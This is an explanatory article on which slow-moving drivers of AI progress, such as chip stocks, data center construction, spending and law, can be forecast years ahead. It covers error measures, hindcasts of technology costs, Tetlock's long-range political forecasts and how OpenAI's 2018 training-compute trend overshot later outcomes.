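# Which slow-moving drivers of AI progress can be forecast years ahead

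## What makes a driver of AI progress slow, and what counts as predicting it

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) depends on specialised chips, data centers, electricity, money, better algorithms and law. Each of these is a driver, meaning an input or condition that affects how fast AI systems improve. Some drivers change gradually enough that forecasters might get them roughly right several years ahead, even where nobody can tell which company will release the strongest model next year or what it will score on a test. Checking whether forecasters have done this takes dated forecasts, known outcomes and a fair standard of comparison.

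### From money to capability

The chain starts with money, which AI developers earn from customers and raise from investors. The cloud companies that serve them spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on long-lived assets (capital expenditure). That money buys chips for data centers. Because some chips are faster than others, analysts count them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power. Developers use some of this capacity for training runs, the long computations that produce models. A run's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it performs. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that training compute for the most notable models has grown 4.1× per year since 2010 and attributes the growth mainly to larger machines. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable.

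More capable AI also brings in money that can fund further progress. Josh You of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, notes in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that annualized revenue at the developer Anthropic rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. In April, the company signed multi-gigawatt expansion deals with Amazon and Google.

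A one-gigawatt data center draws about as much power as a million US homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), which also gives a typical capital cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. Power limits how many chips a site can run, though the limit loosens as chips improve. Based on figures in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since 2024, while the record for power capacity has doubled every ten.

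Algorithms enter at the training run, because a better algorithm reaches the same performance with less compute. *Transformative AI and Compute*, an essay on a 2020 forecasting model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, *Transformative AI and Compute* being one of the clearer accounts of that model, sets the pieces out as a product:

effective compute = spending × computation per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

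Since the factors multiply, so do their growth rates. If a developer spends 1.7 times as much as last year, on chips that are 1.3 times as cost-effective, with algorithms that need half the compute for the same result, its effective compute grows to 1.7 × 1.3 × 2, or about 4.4 times last year's level. Errors also multiply, so a forecaster who is slightly too low on all three factors can be far too low on the product. Cotra also assumed that each factor would eventually level off, and she capped spending on a single training run at about 1% of the largest economy's output.

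Law affects the chain at several points. Export controls determine which countries can buy the best chips, permits affect where and when companies can build, and rules about models can delay a training run or a release. A legal change can therefore stop growth at one point while it continues at the others.

### Measuring change and error

A few terms recur in every comparison of forecasts. The examples of stock, flow and growth below use Epoch AI's estimates of AI chips sold worldwide.

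| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stock | What exists at a moment | About 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 |
| Flow | What a period adds | Roughly 13 million of those 20 million, sold during 2025 |
| Growth rate | The factor by which a quantity multiplies in a year | The stock tripled in 2025: 3× per year |
| Doubling time | How long the quantity takes to double at that rate | At 3× per year, about seven and a half months |
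| Horizon | The time from the forecast to the date it is about | From September 2025 to June 2026: nine months |
| Baseline | A simple rule that a forecast must beat | "It tripled last year, so it will triple again" |
| Skill | How much smaller the forecast's error is than the baseline's | An error half the size of the baseline's: a skill of 0.5 |

For a quantity that multiplies by *g* each year, the doubling time in months is 12 × ln 2 / ln *g*. A forecast's skill is 1 minus the ratio of its error to the baseline's error. Skill is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for one as accurate as the baseline, and negative for a less accurate one.

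Measuring error as the ratio of outcome to forecast allows comparisons across chips, dollars and gigawatts. A ratio of 2 means the outcome was twice the forecast, and 0.5 means it was half. Those two misses are equally large in opposite directions, so it makes sense to compare ratios by the absolute values of their logarithms.

A list of planned data centers can predict total new capacity fairly well even when many of the listed projects are late, so the ratio depends on which of the two is being forecast. SynMax's *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting?* takes a September 2025 list of 168 data center projects, totaling 11 GW, with reported start dates before the end of June 2026. Of that capacity, 5.5 GW came online on time, a ratio of 0.5. But SynMax estimates that about 10 GW came online across the whole market, because projects missing from the list made up most of the shortfall.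 As a forecast of that total, the list has a ratio of about 0.9. SynMax sells a rival forecast based on satellite images, so it has an interest in making reported dates look unreliable, and its own components add up to slightly more than 10 GW, but neither problem is large enough to explain the gap between 0.5 and 0.9.

### Three meanings of "slow"

People call a driver slow for quite different reasons, and each reason supports a different kind of forecast.

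A legal regime is slow because the law on a given matter stays the same in most years. A forecaster can rely on that persistence without understanding much about politics, but small annual risks accumulate. If a rule has a 5% chance of changing in any one year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one change is 23% over five years (1 − 0.95⁵) and 40% over ten. A long period without change also gives little indication of when the change will come or how large it will be.

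The stock of installed chips is slow in another sense. Its level has been multiplying every year, and only its growth rate changes gradually. The case for predicting it is that factories, budgets and orders carry over from one year to the next, and chips already sold stay in the total. World population is the classic example of such a stock. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* reproduces a 1980 forecast that put the population in 2000 at 6.35 billion. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion, or 0.96 times the forecast.

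The existing stock steadies the total much less for chips than for population. Population grows by a percent or two a year, whereas a stock that triples in a year consists mostly of items less than a year old. If chip sales in 2026 merely equalled those of 2025, the stock would still grow by two thirds. If they grew 2.7-fold, as they did in 2025, it would grow 2.8-fold. A 2.7-fold difference in sales therefore leads to a 1.7-fold difference in the stock after one year, so the existing stock dampens changes in sales, but only modestly.

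Small errors in a growth rate also compound. A forecaster who expects 2.5× per year when the true rate is 3× is off by a factor of 1.2 after one year and 2.5 after five. Growth rates sometimes change sharply, too. Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions of computing capacity grew roughly 6× in 2023 and have grown about 2.5× per year since 2024. Anyone who extended the 2023 rate for two more years would have overestimated quarterly additions by a factor of nearly six.

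Data centers take a long time to build, and outsiders can watch the construction. Epoch AI tracks sites through satellite images and permits, starting when the land is cleared. It assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete, and postpones the date if cooling or power equipment is still missing by then. This kind of forecast relies on observing projects already under way, so it needs no theory of growth. But it extends no further ahead than the construction time, so faster building means less warning. Among the sites that Epoch AI tracked in 2025, the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt ranged from 1 to 3.6 years.

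When Epoch AI forecast the growth of Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin in November 2025, the first phase was already standing and easy to date, but the rest was still a plan, which changed within months. Epoch expected the first phase to start operating in March 2026. Its June 2026 table is consistent with that, showing no capacity in late January and 450,000 H100-equivalents by mid-April. Epoch had also expected the full site, with about 5 million H100-equivalents, by September 2027. The June table no longer includes that figure, and its last entry for the site is 890,000 in February 2027.

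Sources disagree about how reliably data centers stay on schedule once construction begins. SynMax's *2026 Won't Deliver 21 GW of Data Centers* reports that the delays occur before ground is broken and that projects under construction are on schedule. But Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* cites a Financial Times estimate, also based on SynMax data, that major projects would miss their deadlines by more than three months, which the companies deny.

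### Easy to forecast, and how much it tells

A forecaster could predict the world's chip stock exactly and still learn little about the best AI models, because most of the chips are probably used elsewhere. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used about 20% to 30% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and that adding the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta probably leaves the total under half. The rest runs things like recommender systems and smaller developers' models. Developers' shares can also change quickly, which a forecast of the total would not show. If two developers hold 20% of world compute and quadruple their own each year while the world total triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years.

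The same chips can also do more or less useful work. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps, grew 4.6× in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6×. Even when an input grows steadily, the results can be very uneven. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown roughly 5× per year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4× to 6×. The cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by between 9× and 900× per year, depending on the level chosen.

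Planners want long-range forecasts anyway, because their commitments last for years. Whoever pays for a data center today needs some idea of the market when it opens, and a ministry drafting a law needs some idea of what AI will be like when the law takes effect. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and the researchers checked, argues that some inputs carry "genuine predictive signal". Its examples are trends in compute, which follow from hardware economics, and investment, which reflects bets by people with money at stake. These are reasons to expect the inputs to be predictable, but they don't show that past forecasts of them were accurate. People with money at stake also supplied many of the start dates on SynMax's list. The RAND researchers complain that the field lacks resolved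 forecasts, and they advise planners to prepare for several scenarios instead of a single date.

### Two views of long-range forecasting

People have long disagreed about how much to expect from forecasts of this length. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, call the two camps Radical Skeptics and Moderate Meliorists. Skeptics hold that predictability fades quickly everywhere, because small disturbances accumulate and can push events onto a new course, and nobody can measure them well enough to foresee where. They attribute the occasional long-range success to luck or an easy question. Meliorists accept that predictability fades but think it fades at different rates. They argue that some systems have forces that pull them back towards a stable path, and that even the shocks are partly foreseeable.

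Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 that reached up to 25 years ahead. Errors grew with the horizon about 2.5 times faster for questions on national borders than for questions on the spread of nuclear weapons, and specialists beat generalists only on the weapons questions. This supports the Meliorists' view that errors grow at different rates for different topics. It is weak evidence for any broader claim, because the study had few forecasters and the researchers deliberately chose questions that forecasters had a chance of predicting well.

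The small number of buyers gives the Skeptics an extra argument about AI. By Epoch AI's count, five companies held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so the whole trend could shift if one or two of them changed their plans. Meliorists can answer that existing orders and half-finished buildings limit how sharply the trend can change in a year or two, but that answer is much weaker over five years.

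The weapons questions also show that a forecaster can usually be right without having skill. The answer was yes for five of the 42 questions on whether a given country or group would openly become a nuclear power within 25 years. Someone who answered "no change" every time would have been right on 37, or 88%. Their skill would be zero measured against a "no change" baseline, because the answers are identical. They would also have missed India, Pakistan and North Korea, the cases where a warning would have had any value.

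Conversely, a forecast that was plainly wrong can score well. If the past growth rate pointed to 20, a forecaster predicted 40, and the quantity ended up at 60, the forecaster's ratio is 1.5 and the baseline's is 3, so the skill is 1 − ln 1.5 / ln 3, or 0.63. The score depends on the baseline, and the right baseline differs by driver. "No change" is hard to beat when forecasting a law. Almost any guess beats it for a stock of chips that triples in a year, so a forecaster there should get credit only for beating the trend.

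## How forecasts over many years are tested

Beating the trend means little until someone has measured how far off the trend itself tends to be. A ten-year forecast made today can't be scored until 2036, so researchers rely on two faster methods. In a hindcast, they apply a fixed rule to the data from before some past date and compare the result with what followed. Alternatively, they score forecasts that people wrote down decades ago. A hindcast can produce thousands of results but tests only a mechanical rule. Old forecasts test human judgment, but very few of them are precise enough to score.

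### Hindcasts of technology costs

*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) tests forecasts on historical data, using the earlier costs of a technology to predict its later, already known costs. The technologies range from transistors and solar panels to milk and beer. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 data series, mostly from a database at the Santa Fe Institute, and kept the 53 that showed a statistically significant improvement. They used what data they could find, and many of the series are for industrial chemicals and end abruptly because they come from a 1972 book.

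The forecasting rule generalises Moore's law, the prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Under this rule, each technology's cost falls by a roughly constant percentage a year, but the percentage differs between technologies. Each forecast used six consecutive years of data, which give five yearly changes in the logarithm of cost, and assumed that the average of those changes would continue. Repeating this for every starting year and every horizon up to 20 years that the data allowed gave 6,391 forecasts.

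The rule comes from a model that statisticians call a random walk with drift. If *y* is the logarithm of the cost, then

*y* (this year) = *y* (last year) + μ + *n*

where μ is the drift, or average yearly change, and *n* is a random shock that averages zero and has a standard deviation of K. The shocks accumulate. If a cost falls unusually far in one year, the next year starts from that lower level, and nothing pulls the cost back to the old line. Analysts more often fit a straight line through the logarithms and treat every deviation from it as temporary, which can make distant forecasts look safer than they are. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially at short horizons.

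The model also implies how large the errors should be. Suppose a forecaster estimates the trend by averaging m past yearly changes, then forecasts τ years ahead. The τ new shocks are independent and each has a variance of K², so together they add τK² to the expected squared error. The forecaster has probably misjudged the trend as well. The average of m changes has a variance of K²/m, and applying it over τ years multiplies that variance by τ², which adds τ²K²/m. The past shocks that distorted the trend estimate are independent of the future ones, so the total expected squared error is K²(τ + τ²/m).

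In practice the forecaster doesn't know K either, and has to estimate it from the same m changes. A short stretch of data sometimes looks calmer than the series really is, and the errors then come out very large compared with the estimated K. Allowing for this adds a factor at the front:

expected squared error ÷ estimated K² = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The factor is 2 when m is 5 and falls to 1.15 when m is 16. Accumulated shocks and a misjudged trend contribute equally to the forecast error when the horizon is as long as the record behind the forecast. At longer horizons, the misjudged trend contributes more. With five yearly changes (m = 5) and a 20-year horizon, the shocks contribute 20 and the trend 80.

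The actual errors grew with the horizon much as this formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to shocks that tend to run in the same direction from one year to the next. When they added a parameter for this tendency and set it to 0.63, the predicted errors matched the observed ones well at almost every horizon. But they chose 0.63 to fit those errors, which makes the match less impressive. When they estimated the parameter from the individual series instead, it averaged about 0.25, and the model with that value failed their test of how the errors spread. There is therefore good evidence for how errors grow with the horizon, but weaker evidence for how large they are to begin with.

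Structural breaks, or lasting changes of trend, threaten any such rule because they make old data misleading. If they were common, a short recent window would forecast better than a long one, but Farmer and Lafond found that errors shrank as the window lengthened from 4 to 16 yearly changes. Their data contain several clear breaks, but not enough to reverse this result. The finding is an average over dozens of technologies, most of them slow-moving, so it can't rule out a recent break in any one series. For example, the growth of AI computing capacity slowed sharply after 2023.

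The formula can also convert a past trend into the probability of a future outcome. Solar module prices had fallen by about 10% a year up to 2013, with a K of 0.15. Using 33 yearly changes and allowing for correlated shocks, Farmer and Lafond estimated a roughly 5% chance that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

### A worked example for something that grows fast

A quantity that has grown 2.5-fold a year for five years, close to the recent pace for AI chips, will grow 2.5⁵-fold, or about 98-fold, over the next five if the trend continues. With m and τ both 5, the accumulated shocks and the misjudged trend contribute 5 each, and the factor for an estimated K doubles their sum to 20. The typical error in the natural logarithm is K times the square root of 20, or about 4.5K. If K is 0.3, the error is 1.34, equivalent to a factor of 3.8. Growth of anywhere between 25-fold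 and 370-fold would then be unremarkable.

The 0.3 is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improved faster were also noisier:

K ≈ 0.02 + 0.76 × yearly log improvement

They knew of no reason to expect this relation beforehand, but they suggest that investors in technology may face a trade-off between risk and return, or that faster improvement may amplify fluctuations. For a yearly log improvement of 0.92, the relation gives a K of 0.72 and a typical error of a factor of about 25. The range would then run from about 4-fold to about 2,400-fold growth, which is too wide to plan around.

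That figure is probably too pessimistic. The factor of 2 belongs in the formula only when K is estimated from the same five changes, and the K of 0.72 comes from a line fitted to dozens of technologies. Without the factor, the typical error is about 10. Allowing for correlated shocks, with Farmer and Lafond's value of 0.63, raises it to about 18. The line is also based on little data at this speed. Only five of the 53 technologies (transistors, memory chips, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing) improved by more than 0.2 a year in logarithms. DNA sequencing is the nearest to 0.92, at 0.84, with 13 years of data and a K of 0.83. Transistors improved by 0.50 a year with a K of only 0.24, where the line predicts 0.40. Farmer and Lafond also fitted a curve to the same points, with both axes in logarithms, which gives a K of 0.48 at a rate of 0.92.

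| K | Source of K | Typical error if K is certain and shocks are independent | Same, with correlated shocks | Typical error if K comes from the five changes and shocks are independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Illustration | 2.6× | 3.4× | 3.8× |
| 0.48 | Curve in logarithms | 4.5× | 6.8× | 8.4× |
| 0.72 | Straight line | 10× | 18× | 25× |

Every number in the 0.48 and 0.72 rows also depends on the assumption that a relation between how fast costs change and how noisy those changes are carries over to quantities such as chips or gigawatts, which nobody has shown. Farmer and Lafond tested only costs, and their exploratory work on production suggested that it is more likely than cost to depart systematically from an exponential trend. If so, forecasts that extend the growth of a quantity should have larger errors than forecasts that extend a fall in cost with the same K.

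### The 13 technologies that did not improve

Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their 66 series because the data did not show convincingly that costs had fallen. These included crude oil, petrol, US corn and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. They chose which series to drop using the full record, including years that the hindcasts then treated as the future, so a forecaster in 1970 could not have known which technologies to exclude.

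Excluding technologies that fail the significance test probably doesn't affect the error formula, which doesn't contain the drift and so should apply just as well to a cost with no trend. The exclusion does more to make improvement look persistent. A technology that improved early and then stalled is more likely to fail the test, and dropping it removes forecasts that were too optimistic. Even without those series, progress at the longest horizons was slightly slower than the rule predicted, though Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias at horizons up to 11 years.

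The relation between speed and noise also looks closer than it is, because noisy series that improve slowly drop out, leaving mostly steadier ones at the slow end of the line. US corn became cheaper by about 2% a year, for which the straight line gives a K of 0.035, but its actual K was 0.17. Onshore gas pipelines improved at a similar rate and had a K of 0.14.

Farmer and Lafond checked whether their results depended on the choice of technologies. They repeated the analysis 10,000 times, each time removing about half of the 53 technologies at random, and the errors kept growing in the same way. But the check left out the 13 technologies they had already excluded, so it can't show how including those would have changed the results. People who forecast the inputs to AI face a similar problem, since they usually pick a quantity because it has been growing fast.

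### Does production predict cost better than time does?

A forecaster with some idea of why costs fall should do better than one who only extends a trend line. The best-known proposed explanation is Wright's law, named after a 1936 study of aircraft manufacture, which holds that cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) compared Wright's law with the simple time trend on 51 of the same technologies. Wright's law was only slightly more accurate, even though the test gave it a large advantage by assuming that the forecaster already knew future production.

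Wright's law and a constant time trend tend to give similar forecasts because cumulative production usually grows at a steady rate. If the log of cumulative production rises by *r* a year, and each unit of that rise changes the log of cost by ω, then the log of cost changes by ω*r* a year, which is also a constant trend. For solar modules, ω was −0.380 and *r* was 0.318, so Wright's law implies a yearly change of −0.121, the same as the time trend. Wright's law can forecast better than the time trend only when production grows unevenly, and a real forecaster would have to predict production too.

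The two rules differ more when someone can decide how much to produce. If making more of something lowers its cost, a government or company can speed up the fall by buying more, which a time trend doesn't account for. Lafond and colleagues stress that although the correlation between production and cost is well established, it isn't well established that higher production causes lower costs. Lower costs can also increase demand and therefore production.

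While working out why the two rules agree, Lafond and colleagues derived how much smoother a cumulative total is than the yearly production that feeds it. The yearly growth of the total varies approximately √tanh(*g*/2) times as much as the growth of production, where *g* is the average log growth of production. The total's growth is less than a quarter as variable as production's when production grows by 10% a year, but about two thirds as variable when production grows 2.5-fold a year, which fits the weak smoothing in the stock of AI chips.

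### Judgments from 1988 and 1997

Borders and nuclear policies rarely change, and they change suddenly when they do, so a random walk models them poorly. Forecasters instead give a probability of change. The forecasts that Tetlock and colleagues scored are among the few of this kind old enough to check 25 years later.

In 1988, 13 people, four of them specialists in nuclear proliferation, judged how likely each of 21 countries or groups was to declare itself a nuclear power, with at least one verifiable test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people, 11 of them proliferation specialists, did the same for a list of 21. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions would break away, and nine of them were specialists in that field. On each topic, the rest were generalists, highly educated people without the relevant specialism.

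Tetlock and colleagues scored each judgment with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while always answering 50% scores 0.25.

Two simple rules served as benchmarks for the forecasters. The first always predicts no change. It scores 1 for each change it misses and 0 otherwise, so its average score equals the share of questions on which a change occurred. The second uses that share as the probability of change for every question. This is a demanding standard because nobody in 1997 knew how many borders would change by 2022.

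| Topic and horizon | Share that happened | "No change" | Share as probability | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear, 10 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
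| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Over all horizons, nuclear specialists had an average error of 0.034, compared with 0.057 for generalists. On borders, specialists did no better than generalists, with average errors of 0.097 and 0.092. At 25 years, the nuclear specialists' error was half that of the rule that used the true share, which is a skill of about 0.5. The border forecasters' skill was only about 0.1 against that rule and about 0.35 against a forecast of "no change".

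Both the nuclear specialists and the generalists were well calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities matched how often the events occurred, and the specialists were hardly better. The specialists were better at distinguishing the cases that happened from those that didn't. At 25 years, they gave an average of 72% to the cases that happened and 9% to the rest, while generalists gave 52% and 13%. On borders, the specialists' averages were 37% and 14%. A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without this ability by giving every case the same probability, equal to the share of cases that happen.

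Tetlock and colleagues found that errors grew 2.5 times faster for borders than for nuclear weapons. That ratio comes from two regressions, in which the Brier score rose by 0.005 a year for borders and 0.002 for nuclear weapons. Because these figures are rounded, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.8 to 3.7. The difference still seems real. Between 5 and 25 years, forecasters' errors rose about twice as much for borders as for nuclear weapons, while the error of the rule that used the true share rose by 0.08 on both topics. Averaging several people's probabilities helped on both topics, and most at 25 years, where much of the disagreement between individuals seems to have been noise.

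### How risk adds up over time

The forecasters gave separate answers for 5, 10 and 25 years, so Tetlock and colleagues could also check whether those answers fitted together. The test was the same compounding that applies to changes in the law. If an event has a probability *f* in each of T independent periods, the chance that it happens at least once is

1 − (1 − *f*)^T

Under the compounding formula, someone who gives a 20% risk for the next five years should give 36% for ten years (two periods) and 67% for 25 years (five periods). Adding the risks would give 40% and 100%. The actual answers differed from the compounding formula by 0.08 on average, and from the sums by 0.10. People whose first answer was 10% or more mostly raised their later answers too little. The nuclear specialists came closest to the formula.

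The formula is a sound way to check a single case, but it can mislead when applied to an average. In the border data, 10% of the questions had resolved as yes after five years. Compounding that rate gives 41% after 25 years, but the actual share was 23%. A likely explanation is that some borders were much more fragile than others. The most fragile ones changed early, and those that remained were safer than the original average.

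The same thing would happen with laws. Suppose half of a set of rules have a 10% chance of changing each year and the other half never change. After ten years, about 33% of the rules would have changed. Compounding the first-year average risk of 5% gives 40%, which is too high because the rules that can change make up a shrinking share of those that haven't yet. Forecasting from an average rate therefore tends to overestimate long-run change unless the cases have similar risks.

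### What a few old forecasts can support

The nuclear result comes from very few events. India, Pakistan and North Korea account for all the positive answers, and Pakistan and North Korea count twice because both groups judged them. Tetlock and colleagues report a highly significant difference between specialists and generalists, based on 126 average scores. But those scores cover 42 questions at three horizons each, and a country that tests a bomb in the first ten years counts again at 25 years, so they are weaker evidence than 126 separate results would be.

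Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. They never made the long-range questions a priority in the larger project, and they gave people about a minute per country. Their scale moved in steps of 10 percentage points, which is too coarse for rare events, and 65% of answers were zero. They add that their easy questions fell in "a placid period of history".

The proliferation specialists' advantage depended partly on how history turned out. Rescoring the forecasts as if Iran had been a nuclear power from 2008 slightly increased it. Rescoring them as if there had been a wider arms race in the Middle East reduced it but didn't remove it. A nuclear war would have reduced it far more. In 1997 the specialists gave an average probability of 5% to nuclear weapons being used in combat within ten years, and the other forecasters gave 13%. The specialists scored better because no such war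 occurred. If one had, their average Brier score on the war questions would have been 0.85, against 0.73 for the others (lower is better).

When a rare event could interrupt a driver of AI progress, forecasters who dismiss the event will have the best record until it happens. Tetlock and colleagues suggest a logarithmic score for such questions, because it penalizes forecasters much more severely than the Brier score does for giving a tiny probability to something that happens.

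### Limits on any test for AI

Many of the records that matter for AI are short. A yearly series that starts in 2022 contains only four changes by 2026. With m at 4, the factor at the front of Farmer and Lafond's formula is 3, and the typical error in the worked example with an estimated K of 0.3 rises from 3.8-fold to 5.7-fold. With 16 changes it would be 2.3-fold. With only three, the formula gives no finite answer. Quarterly figures give a better estimate of K, but splitting the same four years into 16 quarters doesn't change the estimated trend, which depends only on the first and last observations. Old forecasts are also scarce. The forecasting tournament of 2022 can't provide a ten-year test until 2032.

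Hindcasts can also seem to provide more evidence than they do, because the forecasts overlap. A ten-year forecast from 1990 and another from 1991 share nine years of outcomes, so one surprise in those years causes errors in both. Long series also supply far more of the forecasts than short ones. Milk, with 79 years of data, supplies about a fifth of Farmer and Lafond's 6,391 forecasts, and six of the 53 series supply more than half. After the first six years, the milk series has room for only three 20-year stretches that don't overlap. Only nine series are long enough for a 20-year forecast.

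To account for overlap between forecasts, Farmer and Lafond simulated thousands of artificial datasets with the same lengths and overlaps as the real data, then checked whether their real errors would be unusual among them. They also found that giving each technology equal weight did not qualitatively change the results. The drivers of AI progress overlap too. A boom in spending raises chip sales and electricity use at the same time, so three good forecasts for the same two years are much weaker evidence than three good forecasts from different periods.

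Data revisions can distort a hindcast. A hindcast should use only the figures that people had at the time, but archives often keep only the latest version. If analysts later corrected a series, a hindcast on the corrected data uses information that no forecaster had then. Even a small correction can matter a lot when the forecasting rule relies on the first and last observations. If the latest figure is 20% too high, the forecast starts 20% too high and its trend is also too steep. When the trend is measured over five years and projected five years ahead, the two errors compound and the forecast comes out 44% too high.

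The outcome can be just as uncertain. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review of past long-range forecasting exercises, gives the example of a 1967 forecast that about 232 million people aged 14 and over would live in the United States by 2000. Two sources for the actual number disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over. The amount of computing power a private company owns is surely harder to measure than a country's population.

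Many forecasts are too vague to score even with perfect data. Open Philanthropy's examples include a 1964 prediction that automation would have progressed by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Nobody specified what would count, such as a machine that beat people at chess or one that did well on IQ tests and nothing else. By contrast, a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 needs no interpretation. Forecasts of AI's inputs are easier to state precisely than forecasts about intelligence, because they can be given in dollars, chips or gigawatts.

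Open Philanthropy's review of past long-range forecasting exercises mainly found that it is difficult to learn much from them. Even precise forecasts rarely came with a probability, which makes them hard to score, since being right half the time is a good result for someone who claimed 50% confidence but a terrible one for someone who claimed 90%. Most of the exercises also had no baseline for comparison, and often there was no sign that anyone had planned to check the results.

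The scoring method can introduce its own errors. Open Philanthropy commissioned a study of more than 400 old forecasts, and the researchers treated each one as a prediction of when something would first happen. One forecast, made in 1978, was that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would have jobs in 1990. The actual share was 58.5%, or 1.06 times the forecast, but the researchers marked the forecast as wrong because the share had already reached 55% in 1985, five years early.

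## The compute used in the largest training runs

Analysts have tracked the compute used in the largest training runs for longer than most other drivers, but the best-known trend stopped holding almost as soon as it was published. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that this compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 11-fold a year. It increased more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system that DeepMind published in 2017. Doubling every two years, as in Moore's law, would have increased it about sevenfold.

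### How OpenAI measured the trend

OpenAI chose results that were well known, used a lot of compute for their time and were described in enough detail to estimate that compute. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) reports that the trend was based on 15 systems.

OpenAI estimated the compute in two ways. If a paper described the model fully, OpenAI counted the operations needed for one training example and multiplied by the number of examples. Otherwise it multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the training time, usually assuming that the chips did useful work at a third of their top speed. For AlexNet, the two methods gave 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is about 10²⁰ operations). OpenAI aimed to be within a factor of two or three. An error of that size in the estimate for the first or last system would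 change the doubling time by only about a tenth, so measurement error can't explain what came later.

OpenAI thought it would be "a mistake to be confident this trend won't continue in the short term", but cautioned that past trends can't show how long growth will last. The largest runs used hardware costing less than $10 million, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware, so there was room to grow. The post didn't give a date or size that anyone could score. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, made a bolder forecast in 2018, when he told a US House committee that OpenAI expected the trend to continue for five years on existing hardware technology.

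### Two early objections

In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) asked how long anyone could afford such growth. He estimated that AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million. The compute used in the largest experiments was growing tenfold a year, while the price of compute was falling tenfold only every 4 to 12 years. The cost of the largest experiment would therefore rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. At that pace it would reach $20 billion, roughly the research budget of Amazon or Google, in about 3.5 to 4.5 years, and $200 billion, or 1% of US output, in five to six. Specialised chips that made compute a thousand times cheaper would add another three or four years. Carey concluded that the trend could last at most 3.5 to 10 years, and stressed that it might end sooner.

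In *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, a post revised in February 2019, Garfinkel accepted OpenAI's data but drew the opposite conclusion from the many people who took it as a sign that very capable systems were closer than they had thought. He pointed out that if compute had grown faster than people realised, each unit of it had achieved less than they realised, and the growth was less sustainable. He expected progress to slow fairly soon, at a disappointing level, unless something major changed. He noted that people in fields such as drug development usually treat fast-rising research inputs as a warning.

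### The trend after 2018

In 2021 Alex Lyzhov added seven newer models to OpenAI's data. Sevilla and colleagues report that he found the largest model of 2020, the language model GPT-3, had needed only 1.5 times the compute of AlphaGo Zero. Compute had therefore doubled less than once from 2018 to 2021, while the trend implied about 10.6 doublings, a factor of about 1,500. The ratio of outcome to forecast was about 0.001; for a forecast of no change, it would have been 1.5.

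Brockman's five years ended in mid-2023. Extending the trend from Carey's figure for AlphaGo Zero, which converts to 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, gives about 1.7 × 10²⁹ FLOP by then. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, GPT-4, which OpenAI released that March, was the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-4 therefore used around one ten-thousandth of the compute that the trend predicted.

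Extending the trend to July 2025 gives 2.8 × 10³¹ FLOP. The largest estimate that Epoch AI has published is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4, which xAI released that month. The trend was too high by a factor of about 55,000. A 2017 forecast that no training run would use more compute than AlphaGo Zero would have been too low by a factor of about 3,100, a smaller error despite nearly eight years of rapid growth.

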